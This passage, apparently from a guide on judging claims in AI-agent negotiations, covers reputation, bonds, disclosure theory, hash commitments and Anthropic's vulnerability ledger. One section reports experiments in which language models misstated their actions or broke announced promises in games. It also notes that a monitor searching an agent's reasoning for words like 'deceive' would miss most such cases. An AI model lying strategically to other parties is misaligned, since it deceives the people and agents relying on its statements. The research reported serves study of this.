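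The buyer should therefore be wary of the last order before a supplier leaves the market, and of unusually large orders. A supplier that has been honest about twenty small orders may have been waiting for one worth ten times as much. Its record is evidence of how it behaves when little is at stake, but the buyer can't assume it will behave the same way when more is at stake.

Reputation also fails if a speaker can escape a bad record by changing names. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem on the early internet, where anyone could misbehave and return as a stranger. If traders treat strangers as well as established partners, someone with a bad record loses nothing by changing names, so the record deters nobody. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a record. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in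 a large population of randomly matched players who can change identities and occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than this arrangement.

The dues apply to honest newcomers as well as to cheats who return under new names. AI agents make the problem worse, since a company can start another agent under another name in seconds. A buyer would do better to tie a supplier's record to something harder to replace than its agent's name, such as the supplier's company registration.

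### Bonds and warranties

A supplier without a reputation can put up money instead. A bond is a sum that the speaker deposits and forfeits if its claim turns out to be false. Suppose again that a lie gains the supplier 20. The supplier keeps that gain whatever happens later, and the probability that someone exposes the lie is 0.3. With a bond of B, the liar's expected gain is

20 − 0.3B,

which is negative only if B is more than 20/0.3, or about 67. The bond has to be more than three times the gain because the liar usually gets away with it. If exposure also forced the supplier to return the 20, the liar would keep it only 70% of the time, and a bond of about 47 would be enough. If the probability of exposure were 0.03 instead of 0.3, the supplier would have to put up 667 to make the original claim credible.

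The same calculation applies to the dues newcomers pay to establish a name. If an exposed liar can return under a new name, a lie that gains 20 and has a 0.3 chance of being exposed is unprofitable only if the new name costs more than about 67 to establish.

A promise to pay 67 wouldn't make the claim believable if the supplier could declare bankruptcy first, so somebody else has to hold the money. The buyer also shouldn't decide whether the claim was false. It loses 30 on a bad batch, and if it could collect 67 by declaring a batch bad, it would have a reason to do so even when the batteries worked.

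What a supplier pays under a warranty depends on how the batteries perform, regardless of what the supplier knew. Suppose 60% of bad batches and 5% of good ones fail within a year, and the supplier promises to pay W if this one does. A supplier with a bad batch that earns 20 on the sale expects to make 20 − 0.6W, so it will not offer the warranty if W is above 33. A supplier with a good batch that earns 10 on the sale expects to make 10 − 0.05W, so it can afford any W below 200. If W is between 33 and 200, only suppliers with good batches gain by offering the warranty, so the buyer can infer from the offer that the batch is good. If both kinds of batch failed equally often in the first year, a one-year warranty could not distinguish them.

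The warranty may make belief unnecessary. If W is 50, a buyer with a bad batch receives 30 on average, which covers its loss of 30. The buyer can then order without deciding whether the tests exist, as long as the supplier will still be there to pay.

Bonds deter lies but not honest mistakes. Suppose a bond deters every supplier that would knowingly make a false claim. A passing report exists for half of the good batches and, through laboratory error, for 5% of the bad ones. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.05, or 10, which raises the buyer's belief from 0.4 to 0.87, enough to justify the order. About one in eight of the suppliers making the claim is still honestly mistaken.

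### When nobody will ever be able to check

The required bond grows as a false claim becomes less likely to be exposed, and if exposure is impossible, no bond is large enough. Reputation also fails then, because the buyer can't keep a record of how accurate claims were if they are never shown to be right or wrong.

Hidden evidence is less of a problem if the buyer can eventually observe the outcome. The buyer may never see the laboratory report, but it will find out whether the batteries work, which is enough to enforce a warranty. The warranty would not expose a supplier that invented its tests but happened to have a good batch, though the buyer would lose nothing on this order.

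Some outcomes are almost as hard to observe as the evidence. If a supplier says that confidential tests found a fire risk of one in a million per cell, a buyer of 1,000 cells will almost certainly see no fire. But even if the risk were a hundred times higher, about nine in ten such buyers would still see none. And if the supplier's agent says that a rival has made a higher offer it isn't allowed to show, a buyer that pays more will probably never learn whether the rival existed.

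A speaker's record on claims that the buyer could check is weaker evidence for a claim that the buyer cannot check. A speaker that is honest by disposition will be honest about both, but a strategic speaker has a reason to be accurate only where the buyer can check. Fifty confirmed delivery dates are consistent with either kind of speaker, so they should raise the buyer's trust in the claim about the rival's offer much less than its trust in the next delivery date.

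Even a small chance of a later check can make a claim more credible. If an auditor with access to the confidential files examines one claim in ten and always recognises a false one, a penalty of more than 200 deters a lie that would gain the speaker 20. A speaker can also use a hash commitment, described in a later section, to fix the content of its evidence now and reveal it later. If no later check is possible, the listener has to rely on shared interests or on the speaker being unwilling to lie even when lying is safe.

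### What language models do with free statements

Several experiments have measured how often language models lie in such games. An early one, Taylor and Bergen's *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), covered 18 models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which newer systems have since replaced. Each model chose between two actions and wrote a free-form message to another player, which then made its own choice. The basic instructions did not mention lying. A trial counted as a misrepresentation if the model announced one action and took the other. Each model played each condition 144 times.

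In the main game, Matching Pennies, one player wins exactly what the other loses, so each player can gain by misleading the other. Before correction for multiple comparisons, eleven of the 18 models misrepresented their action significantly more often in this game than in one where every payoff was zero. Only four did so significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in Stag Hunt, where both players can get their best result together. When the other player had already chosen, so that the message could not affect the outcome, eleven models misrepresented their action significantly less often. Models that scored higher on two reasoning tests tended to adjust more to some of these changes to the game, with correlations of roughly 0.55.

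The highest rate of misrepresentation in Matching Pennies was about 50%. Taylor and Bergen note that an ideally rational player facing another such player would also lie half the time. With two possible actions, a message that is false half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1, as the theory predicts when interests are completely opposed.

When they also added the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong", eight models misrepresented significantly less. GPT-4 Turbo stopped altogether, while Llama 3 70B continued at a fairly high rate. An instruction can work like one of Kartik's lying costs, but a buyer's agent doesn't normally see the supplier's instructions, so it can't know whether they contain such a sentence or the opposite.

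*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept their promises in six games for three to five players, such as sharing a fishery or paying into a common fund. Each model saw every player's public announcement, including its own, and then privately chose its real action. On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

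These figures do not show that the models set out to deceive. The experimenters assigned the announcements, so no model chose the promise it broke. They also told each model to maximise its own payout, which conflicted with keeping any promise that reduced that payout. Many of the broken promises did the group no harm. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the others, compared with 38.4% when their gain came at the group's expense. Another model, GPT-5.1, reviewed the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and found that most showed little or no explicit awareness of breaking one. A monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for words like "deceive" would therefore miss most of these cases.

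The results for the common fund are more useful to a listener than the average. Each player has five tokens and announces how many it will contribute, from none to five. GPT-5 departed from its announcement 83% of the time, or about five times in six. A player that always contributes nothing would be expected to do so at the same rate, since five of the six possible announcements promise a contribution. If GPT-5 was doing this, its announcements carried no information. Qwen3-30B never broke its announcement in this game, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so a little under half the time. The reliability of an announcement therefore depends on which model makes it, but a listener often doesn't know which model it is talking to.

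Free messages had a more encouraging effect in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, by Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026). Pairs of small models (seven to nine billion parameters) played ten rounds of one of four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each player sent the other a one-sentence message before every round. Players switched actions between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. With messages, play became significantly more stable in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less stable in five.

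Average payoffs also rose in all four games, and the players jointly chose the first action, which is the cooperative one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 26 to 30 percentage points more often, depending on the game. This fits the idea that talk is more useful in repeated dealings than in a single encounter, though the two 2026 experiments differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison. Part of the improvement may reflect how oddly the models behaved without messages, when two of them, Qwen and Granite, switched actions more than 90% of the time, even in games where one action was always better. Lorè and colleagues measured how steadily the agents played, not whether their messages were true.

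In all three experiments, models made statements about their own actions, which the researchers could compare with what the models then did. A supplier's agent that cites a confidential report is making a claim about the world, and it may not have seen the report. Still, the experiments show that a model's honesty can vary with its payoffs, its instructions and whether its message can influence anyone. So a buyer's agent should not assume that a model will be as truthful in a price negotiation as it was in a cooperative task.

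## What a refusal to show evidence reveals

Any supplier can say that its batteries are good. But a supplier with a real test report could usually send it, so the buyer's agent can learn something if the supplier doesn't. Economists study this problem as verifiable disclosure. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) describes a speaker who can make any true statement about the facts, however vague. Suppose the report gives each batch a quality score between 0 and 1. A supplier whose batch scored 0.7 can prove that the score is 0.7, prove only that it is at least 0.5, or prove nothing, but it cannot prove a score of 0.9.

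### Why a supplier might reveal everything

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that such speakers may end up disclosing everything, including bad news. Suppose that every score is equally likely, that sending the report is free, and that the buyer pays a price equal to the score it expects. If no supplier sent its report, the buyer would pay 0.5, the average score, for each batch. A supplier with a score of 0.8 could get 0.8 by sending its report, and every other supplier above 0.5 would also gain by sending one. The suppliers still silent would then have scores between 0 and 0.5, so the buyer would pay only 0.25 for a batch without a report. Suppliers between 0.25 and 0.5 would now gain by sending theirs, and the price would fall to 0.125. The price would keep halving until every supplier with a score above 0 had a reason to disclose.

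Economists call this unravelling. The buyer can reach the same result without going through the rounds. Whatever price it offers for a batch without a report, the suppliers who accept will have scores below that price, averaging half of it, so the buyer overpays at any price above 0. It should therefore assume the worst about any supplier that refuses to show its report, and this scepticism makes suppliers disclose.

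The buyer in this example knows that every supplier has a report and can send it for free. The report gives an exact score, and every increase in the buyer's estimate earns the supplier more money. Unravelling can fail if any of these conditions does not hold. Many certificates, for example, show only that a batch passed, so a supplier with a score of 0.95 can't use one to distinguish itself from a supplier with 0.75. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) describes this as partial verifiability, where some speakers have no message that sets them apart from all others.

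The argument also depends on the buyer responding to small differences. Suppose the buyer can only order or decline, and orders if it expects a score of at least 0.6. A supplier could then prove only that its score is "at least 0.2". If every supplier above 0.2 does this, their average score is 0.6, so the buyer orders. A supplier with 0.9 gains nothing by being more precise, and one with 0.3 makes a sale it would lose by giving the exact figure. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) therefore ties full revelation to a listener who can adjust its action continuously. In another equilibrium, the buyer reads "at least 0.2" as exactly 0.2, and only batches scoring 0.6 or more sell. The buyer does better in this equilibrium, so it should ask for the exact score and treat a vague answer as the lowest figure consistent with it.

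Silence sometimes gives no grounds for scepticism, because the speaker would prefer it whatever the truth was. In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) describe an incumbent who knows whether the left-wing or the right-wing challenger would be better for a voter. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the other and 0.9 from re-electing the incumbent. The incumbent would lose the election by revealing either answer, so silence does not suggest one more than the other. The voter should continue to think the two equally likely and re-elect the incumbent. A battery distributor that won't name the factory it buys from may be in this position, since the buyer could go straight to the factory whichever one it was. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), which keeps Grossman and Milgrom's rules of evidence but considers a broader class of games, finds outcomes ranging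 from full revelation to none.

### When proof has a price

Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) studied speakers who have to pay to disclose. Suppose that sending the report costs a supplier 0.1, perhaps in fees to the laboratory. Let t be the score at which a supplier is indifferent between sending it and staying silent. Silent suppliers have scores between 0 and t, so the buyer pays t/2 for their batches. The supplier at t gets t − 0.1 if it discloses, and therefore

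t − 0.1 = t/2, which gives t = 0.2.

Suppliers with scores below 0.2 stay silent, and the buyer pays 0.1 for their batches. Silence still suggests a poor batch, but not necessarily the worst possible one. In general, the threshold t below which suppliers stay silent is twice the cost of disclosing, so at a cost of 0.5 or more nobody discloses.

Every supplier pays the same laboratory fee, but in other ways disclosure does more harm to those with the best evidence. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon examines why states fight when both sides would save lives and money by settling. One reason he gives is that a state may have to hide its strength to keep it. A state that could win by a surprise attack might extract concessions if it revealed its plans, but its rival would then prepare and the attack would no longer work. The state therefore keeps its plans secret, and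 the rival underestimates it and refuses terms it would otherwise have accepted.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) provides a framework for working out when such a state stays silent. Suppose its strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, proof destroys a fixed share of that strength, and the rival concedes in proportion to the strength it expects to face. If proof destroys 60%, even the strongest state would keep only 0.4 by disclosing, less than the 0.5 it would get if every state stayed silent, so none discloses. If proof destroys only 25%, the strongest state keeps 0.75 and discloses. Unravelling then continues all the way down, because for any concession P that silence might earn, the states that prefer silence have an average strength of only P/1.5, so the rival would concede less. The outcome changes from full disclosure to silence when the loss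 reaches half. As Bertomeu and colleagues point out, a disclosure cost does not by itself prevent full revelation.

At a loss of 60%, full revelation is also an equilibrium if the rival treats silence as a sign of complete weakness. Bertomeu and colleagues consider this equilibrium less plausible. A state could tell its rival to treat silence as a sign of average strength, and every state would gain if the rival agreed.

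The battery buyer can ask what the supplier would lose by proving its claim. If the report contains the recipe for an unusual electrolyte, the suppliers with the best cells may have the most to lose, so a refusal is weak evidence about quality. A refusal is much more suspicious if sending the report would cost a few hundred euros on an order worth a hundred thousand.

### Suppliers who truly cannot disclose

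Ronald Dye (1985), followed by Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988), considered a listener who doesn't know whether the speaker has any evidence. A speaker with no evidence can't prove that it has none, so a speaker with bad evidence can pretend to have none. Likewise, when a contract, law or embargo really does prevent some suppliers from disclosing their reports, suppliers with poor reports can claim to be barred too.

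Suppose a share p of suppliers are truly barred, whatever their scores, and the rest can disclose for free. A free supplier sends its report if the score is at least t, the price that the buyer pays for a batch without one. The buyer then hears nothing from the barred suppliers, whose average score is 1/2, or from the free suppliers below t, whose average is t/2. The price has to equal the average for the two groups together:

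t = [p × 1/2 + (1 − p)t × t/2] / [p + (1 − p)t].

Multiplying out gives (1 − p)t² + 2pt − p = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √p / (1 + √p).

If a quarter of suppliers are barred, t is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. Out of 1,200 suppliers, 300 are barred and have an average score of 1/2. Of the other 900, the 300 with scores below 1/3 also stay silent, and their average is 1/6. The average for all 600 silent suppliers is 1/3, equal to t.

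By the formula, the share of suppliers who stay silent is √p, and the share of those silent suppliers who are truly barred is also √p.

| Suppliers truly barred | Price of a batch without a report | Suppliers who stay silent | Silent suppliers who are truly barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 10% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 0.44 | 80% | 80% |

When few suppliers are actually barred from showing their evidence, most of those who claim to be are withholding evidence they could show. If only 1% are barred, nine others falsely claim to be for each one that is. Even when most suppliers are barred, a batch sold without evidence fetches less than 0.5, the average for all batches.

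The table also shows that suppliers disclose worse reports when the buyer is more confident that they are free to disclose. Dye found the same for speakers who are more likely to have evidence. But Antić and Pei (2026), in *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, find the opposite in a chain where each agent may hold many pieces of evidence and chooses which to pass to the next. An agent that passes on one more favourable item also reveals that it has probably seen another run of unfavourable ones. As messages become more likely to get through, the agents conceal everything except the most favourable kind of evidence. A fifth passing report may therefore make the buyer wonder how many tests the supplier ran, a concern that doesn't arise when everyone knows there is only one report.

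Bertomeu and colleagues treat all these cases as one. Each supplier has a disclosure cost, which it knows and the buyer does not. It sends the report if its score minus that cost is at least the price of silence, P, so P must satisfy

P = average score of suppliers whose score is below P + cost.

A disclosure cost of zero for everyone gives Grossman and Milgrom's unravelling, the same positive cost for everyone gives Verrecchia's threshold, and a cost that is zero for some suppliers and infinite for others gives Dye's result and the formula above. Real markets probably mix these cases. Suppose a quarter of suppliers are barred from disclosing and disclosure costs the others 0.1. The suppliers who are allowed to disclose then do so only if their scores are above 0.44 instead of 0.33, and the share of all suppliers who stay silent rises from 50% to 58%. The price of a silent batch barely changes,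 from 0.333 to 0.341, because the additional silent suppliers have scores fairly close to the old average.

The framework also explains why some speakers volunteer bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to earnings forecasts that company managers chose to publish. Many of these forecasts were worse than expected, which the classical models without random costs rule out. Managers may publish such news if their cost of disclosure is low or they face a penalty for staying silent. The fitted costs were high on average and varied widely. The buyer's agent should therefore not assume that a supplier who sends a mediocre report has made a mistake, or that every silent supplier faces the same cost.

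### Adding that the evidence is excellent

A silent supplier can also say, "We can't show you the report, but it is excellent." If every silent supplier would say this, the buyer hears it from all 600, barred or not, and should still pay 1/3. Nor can the words change how the buyer interprets silence in general, as they could for the states hiding their strength. Bertomeu and colleagues show that when some speakers can disclose freely and the rest cannot disclose at all, silence has only one equilibrium price, so the buyer has no better interpretation to adopt.

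Truthful suppliers raise the price of a batch that is called excellent without a report. Suppose some suppliers are truthful, meaning that they may withhold a report but will call it excellent only if its score is at least 0.8, while the rest call every report they withhold excellent. A truthful supplier who has such a score and is free to share the report will send it, so the only truthful suppliers who make the claim without a report are barred ones with excellent results. If a quarter of all suppliers are barred, the price is 0.38 when half of suppliers are truthful and 0.48 when 80% are. It reaches 0.5, the average for all batches, only when about 82% are truthful.

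As a result, truthful suppliers who cannot honestly call their reports excellent see the price of a batch fall from 0.33 to 0.27. The buyer knows that an untruthful supplier would have made that claim, so it infers that a silent supplier is truthful and has no excellent report.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers a different kind of honest speaker, who always shows all of its evidence. The listener discounts this speaker's message less because it omits nothing. In the battery market, such speakers would also help silent suppliers. If half of the free suppliers always sent their reports, however bad, fewer of the silent ones would be hiding something, and the price that silent suppliers receive would rise from 0.33 to 0.39, even for those still hiding bad results.

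In theory, a barred supplier could make its claims credible by publicly wasting money. Bertomeu and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which a supplier with a score of 0.7 would spend 0.7 on something useless, and the buyer would infer the score from the amount and pay 0.7. The buyer learns the supplier's score, but the supplier ends up with nothing, and Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that speakers would naturally settle on this equilibrium.

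### Checking the bar instead of the evidence

The buyer may not be able to see the report, but it can often check whether the supplier is really barred from showing it. Laws are public, a laboratory may be willing to confirm that its contract forbids disclosure, and an embargo usually has an end date that someone else can confirm. The buyer's agent should find the laboratory's contact details itself, since a dishonest supplier could provide false ones.

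If a quarter of suppliers are barred from showing their reports and this supplier proves it is one of them, the buyer can rule out that it is choosing to hide a bad report. The price the buyer should pay then rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But 1/2 is the average for all batches, so the proof only removes the suspicion caused by the supplier's silence. A buyer that would not have ordered before hearing from the supplier still has no reason to order. The buyer in the earlier example, who needed a belief of 0.75 to order, would stay at 0.4.

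A proven bar does make the supplier's other statements more useful, because suppliers hiding bad reports can no longer pass as barred. The following table gives the price for a batch whose supplier withholds its report but calls it excellent, using the same assumptions about truthful suppliers as before.

| Suppliers who are truthful | Nobody can prove a bar | This supplier has proved its bar |
|---|---|---|
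| None | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.76 |

If every supplier that is barred from disclosing can prove it, the buyer knows that any supplier without such proof is free to disclose. The original argument then applies to those suppliers, and the price the buyer will offer them if they stay silent falls to 0. This would be unfair to a supplier that is barred by a real contract but can't show it because the contract itself is confidential. A buyer should assume the worst about a silent supplier only if barred suppliers can easily prove that they are barred.

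These prices assume that barred suppliers have the same range of scores as everyone else. Some bars are more common when the evidence is bad. An authority investigating battery fires, for example, might forbid the manufacturers involved to discuss their test data. Suppose that such orders cover 40% of batches in the lower half of the range and 10% in the upper half. The average score of the barred batches is then

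(0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.35,

so proving the bar should lower the buyer's estimate below 0.5. If secrecy instead covered 10% of the lower half and 40% of the upper half, as it might for a technology that governments restrict because it works so well, the average would be 0.65. A proven bar would then be evidence of quality in its own right.

The supplier may also have arranged the bar on disclosure. If suppliers could sign a confidentiality agreement after reading their results, those with poor results would do so, and the agreement would be no better than an unproven excuse. The buyer should therefore check that the agreement predates the test. Even then, the supplier may have suspected that the batch was weak and chosen a laboratory that keeps all its results secret. A standing agreement covering every batch is more reassuring than one covering only this batch.

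A real rule may not apply to this report or this buyer, as in the earlier example of a supplier that cites Annex XIII. A contract might forbid the supplier to disclose the laboratory's methods but allow it to disclose the score. The agent should read the clause instead of accepting the supplier's summary, and ask for whatever the clause does not forbid. It should also ask whether anyone can waive the restriction. If the laboratory usually agrees to release results when a client asks, a supplier that won't ask is choosing to withhold them. If an embargo ends on Friday, the buyer may be able to wait.

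### How people and language models read silence

People do not fully apply the unravelling argument. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which one person could disclose private information to another, who then acted on what they knew. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be lenient, and on average their expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were too trusting about what they had not been shown.

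The battery example illustrates the cost of such trust. Suppose no supplier is barred, but the buyer pays 0.3 for a batch without a report. Every supplier below 0.3 will stay silent, and their average score is 0.15, so the buyer overpays by an average of 0.15 per batch. Jin and colleagues' result also suggests that a buyer's agent with no memory of earlier negotiations is at a disadvantage. The company that runs the agent could supply the missing feedback by recording how silent suppliers' batches turned out and including that record in the agent's context.

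A language model also has to notice that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify what had been removed from a text, and they performed poorly. They did worse when there were fewer omissions and substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap. Newer models may be better at this, but a buyer could easily make gaps more noticeable by giving its agent a list of the documents that a supplier would normally provide and having it mark each one as received or withheld.

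Few researchers have tested language models in a disclosure game. The closest example is *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), which uses a game called MixTalk. One model, the sender, describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another, the listener. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts, each with a value from 0 to 4, and chooses which to state, with a small penalty for each one stated. The sender's goal is for the listener to estimate some values accurately and others as high as possible. The listener can check a few of the stated facts, also for a penalty, and then estimates the values of all the facts, including the unstated ones. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, played both roles.

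Mahmud and colleagues ran one variant in which the listener automatically learned the true value of every fact the sender stated. With Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the listener, Grok largely stopped inventing values and instead stated only the facts that favoured it. This is what the theory predicts for a sender that cannot lie. Full unravelling was unlikely in any case, because the sender had to pay for each fact it stated.

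Mahmud and colleagues also measured how far listeners' estimates of omitted facts fell below the average for such facts, which they call pessimism. With 12 facts, it ranged from 0.03 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.10 for Grok. With 24 facts, it was between −0.02 and 0 for Kimi K2, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, so these listeners treated an omission almost as if the sender had been barred from speaking. That could be a mistake, but senders sometimes leave facts out for innocent reasons, such as the effort of stating them. Pessimism alone doesn't show whether the listeners were wrong, because it compares their estimates with the average for all cases instead of the true values of the omitted facts.

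GPT-5 mini was more pessimistic when the listener could verify nothing than when the listener learned the truth of every stated fact. This is harder to reconcile with the unravelling argument, which implies that silence should be most suspicious when the sender could easily have proved its case. The comparison involved only one pair of models, and statements were free in the variant without verification, which may have made omissions look odd there too. Even so, the model may have treated the sender as generally unreliable without inferring what each omission meant.

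The instructions told senders to give plausible reasons for leaving facts out, such as privacy or that a document was "not available yet". Mahmud and colleagues did not compare these excuses with unexplained omissions or with proven bars, so it is unclear whether an excuse makes a model less suspicious. A model's response could be judged against the battery example. With a quarter of suppliers barred, a good listener would value a silent supplier's batch at 1/3 whether or not the supplier claimed to be barred, and at 1/2 once the supplier had proved it.

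## Hash commitments and zero-knowledge proofs as substitutes for disclosure

A supplier that cannot send its test report can still send the buyer something computed from it. A hash commitment is a short code that commits the supplier to the report's contents without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof can convince the buyer that the report has a particular property, such as every temperature staying below a limit, without revealing anything else. In 2026, Anthropic used hash commitments and Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support claims about discoveries they considered too dangerous to publish. Later events let us judge how much outsiders could learn from the commitments and the proof at the time.

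### How a hash commitment works

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. Changing one character of the file changes the code completely. For the functions in common use, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code or to make two files with the same code. The battery supplier could use one as follows:

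1. The supplier's agent adds a long random number to the end of the report.
2. It hashes the file and sends the code to the buyer's agent, which records the date.
3. Later, when the confidentiality ends or a dispute begins, the supplier hands over the file, including the random number.
4. The buyer's agent hashes the file and compares the result with the code it recorded. If they match, the supplier had exactly this file on that date.

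The random number prevents guessing. If the file contained only the batch number and a score between 0.00 and 1.00, the buyer's agent could hash all 101 possible files in an instant and see which one matched.

A matching hash shows that the document existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but not that it is true. A dishonest supplier can hash an invented report as easily as a real one, so the hash adds almost no evidence for the claim when it first arrives. It becomes useful later, because if the batteries start to fail, the supplier can't write a more flattering report and claim to have had it all along. A commitment is more useful if the supplier makes it before the results are known. For example, a supplier that commits to a list of twenty serial numbers before testing can't replace the cells that fail.

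A dishonest supplier could also send two codes, one for a passing report and one for a failing report, and later open whichever suits it. The buyer therefore needs to know about every commitment the supplier has made, and should choose which ones to open. Suppose a supplier commits to reports on 40 batches and says all passed, but ten of the files are empty or show a failure. If the buyer picks eight at random and the supplier has to open them, the buyer has a 92% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

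### Anthropic's thousands of undisclosed vulnerabilities

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it did not plan to make generally available because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic had identified "thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities". More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold its evidence, but it also had a commercial interest in people believing the claim.

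The post offered some support. It described a few flaws in detail, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Professional contractors had also checked 198 of the model's bug reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic also published 15 hashes of unreleased reports and working attacks, and promised to reveal each document within 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

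According to a footnote, the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". There were also only 15 hashes, so even if every file was genuine, they could not establish that there were thousands of vulnerabilities.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic had extrapolated the "thousands" from 198 reviews. It also pointed out that some of the bugs in the post were not critical and that the model had failed to exploit others. A random sample of 198 would have been large enough, giving the 89% a margin of error of about four percentage points whether the total was 2,000 or 20,000. But Anthropic sent the most severe findings to the reviewers first, so the reviewed reports could be better or worse than the rest.

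According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reviewers had by then assessed a larger group of 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. Anyone who took the 89% in April as the share of severe findings that reviewers would confirm as severe was therefore too optimistic. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical in open-source software, and estimated that nearly 3,900 would prove to be that severe.

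### The ledger in November

In May Anthropic also began publishing a ledger of hashes, one for each finding it had reported or planned to report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that once the disclosure period for a flaw ends, anyone can download the document behind its hash, hash it again and compare the two hashes. The document includes a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings at the time. If a reviewer later changes a rating, the page shows the new one beside the original. Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding, which makes it harder to hide mistakes by revealing only the successful findings.

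Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Findings reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reviewed findings confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Findings patched | 629 |
| Entries in the ledger | 7,349 |

These figures strongly support the claim that the models have found thousands of real vulnerabilities. The security firms work for Anthropic, but the maintainers who patched 629 of the flaws mostly have no stake in its reputation. The low number of patches is only weak evidence against the rest, since many maintainers are overloaded and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

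The evidence that thousands of the flaws are severe is weaker. Anthropic compares the model's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings, of which the firms rated 1,411 high or critical. More of the 6,009 confirmed findings may be severe, but this comparison leaves them out. The firms agreed with 96% of the model's high or critical ratings, up from 62.4% in May. The model may have improved, but the rise may also reflect which findings were compared. The comparison covers only findings on the ledger, and those that the firms downgraded may be less likely to appear there because Anthropic gives priority to reporting severe flaws.

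The same problem affects the 94.2% of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real. That rate may not hold for the 31,590 findings they have not reviewed. Based on the reviews alone, the share of all findings that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the unreviewed ones are, to 99%, if all of them are. Anthropic could narrow this range by committing to all 37,966 findings and letting an outsider choose 200 at random for review, which would give the true share to within about seven percentage points.

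Later counts cannot establish how many vulnerabilities Anthropic knew about on 7 April, because the November totals include flaws that its models found afterwards. The ledger's dates cannot establish it either, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. If Anthropic had published a hash for every finding in April, outsiders could now count how many of the documents were genuine, but for that date they have only the 15.

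VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 419 withdrawn entries and about 1,654 duplicates in the ledger, so the 7,349 hashes represent fewer than 7,349 different flaws. It found only 217 entries marked as fixed, far fewer than the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard. It also reported on 34 findings sent to the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Those findings came from a newer service that sends the model's reports to maintainers before anyone has reviewed them. One project is too few to generalise from, but the result is a reason not to apply the 94.2% figure to unreviewed findings.

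Maintainers also tend to rate the flaws as less serious than the model does. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic replies that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that the model doesn't know. That may be right, but the claim of "thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities" still depends on whose ratings are used, which a hash commitment cannot settle.

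Commitments also become weaker evidence if the speaker doesn't open them on time. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found ten entries that were still hidden after Anthropic's 90-day limit, although the policy allows some extensions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for severe flaws from January 2027, which may shorten the wait.

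### How a zero-knowledge proof works

The listener learns nothing about the evidence from a hash commitment until the speaker opens it, but a zero-knowledge proof can establish something about the evidence straight away, even if the speaker never reveals it.

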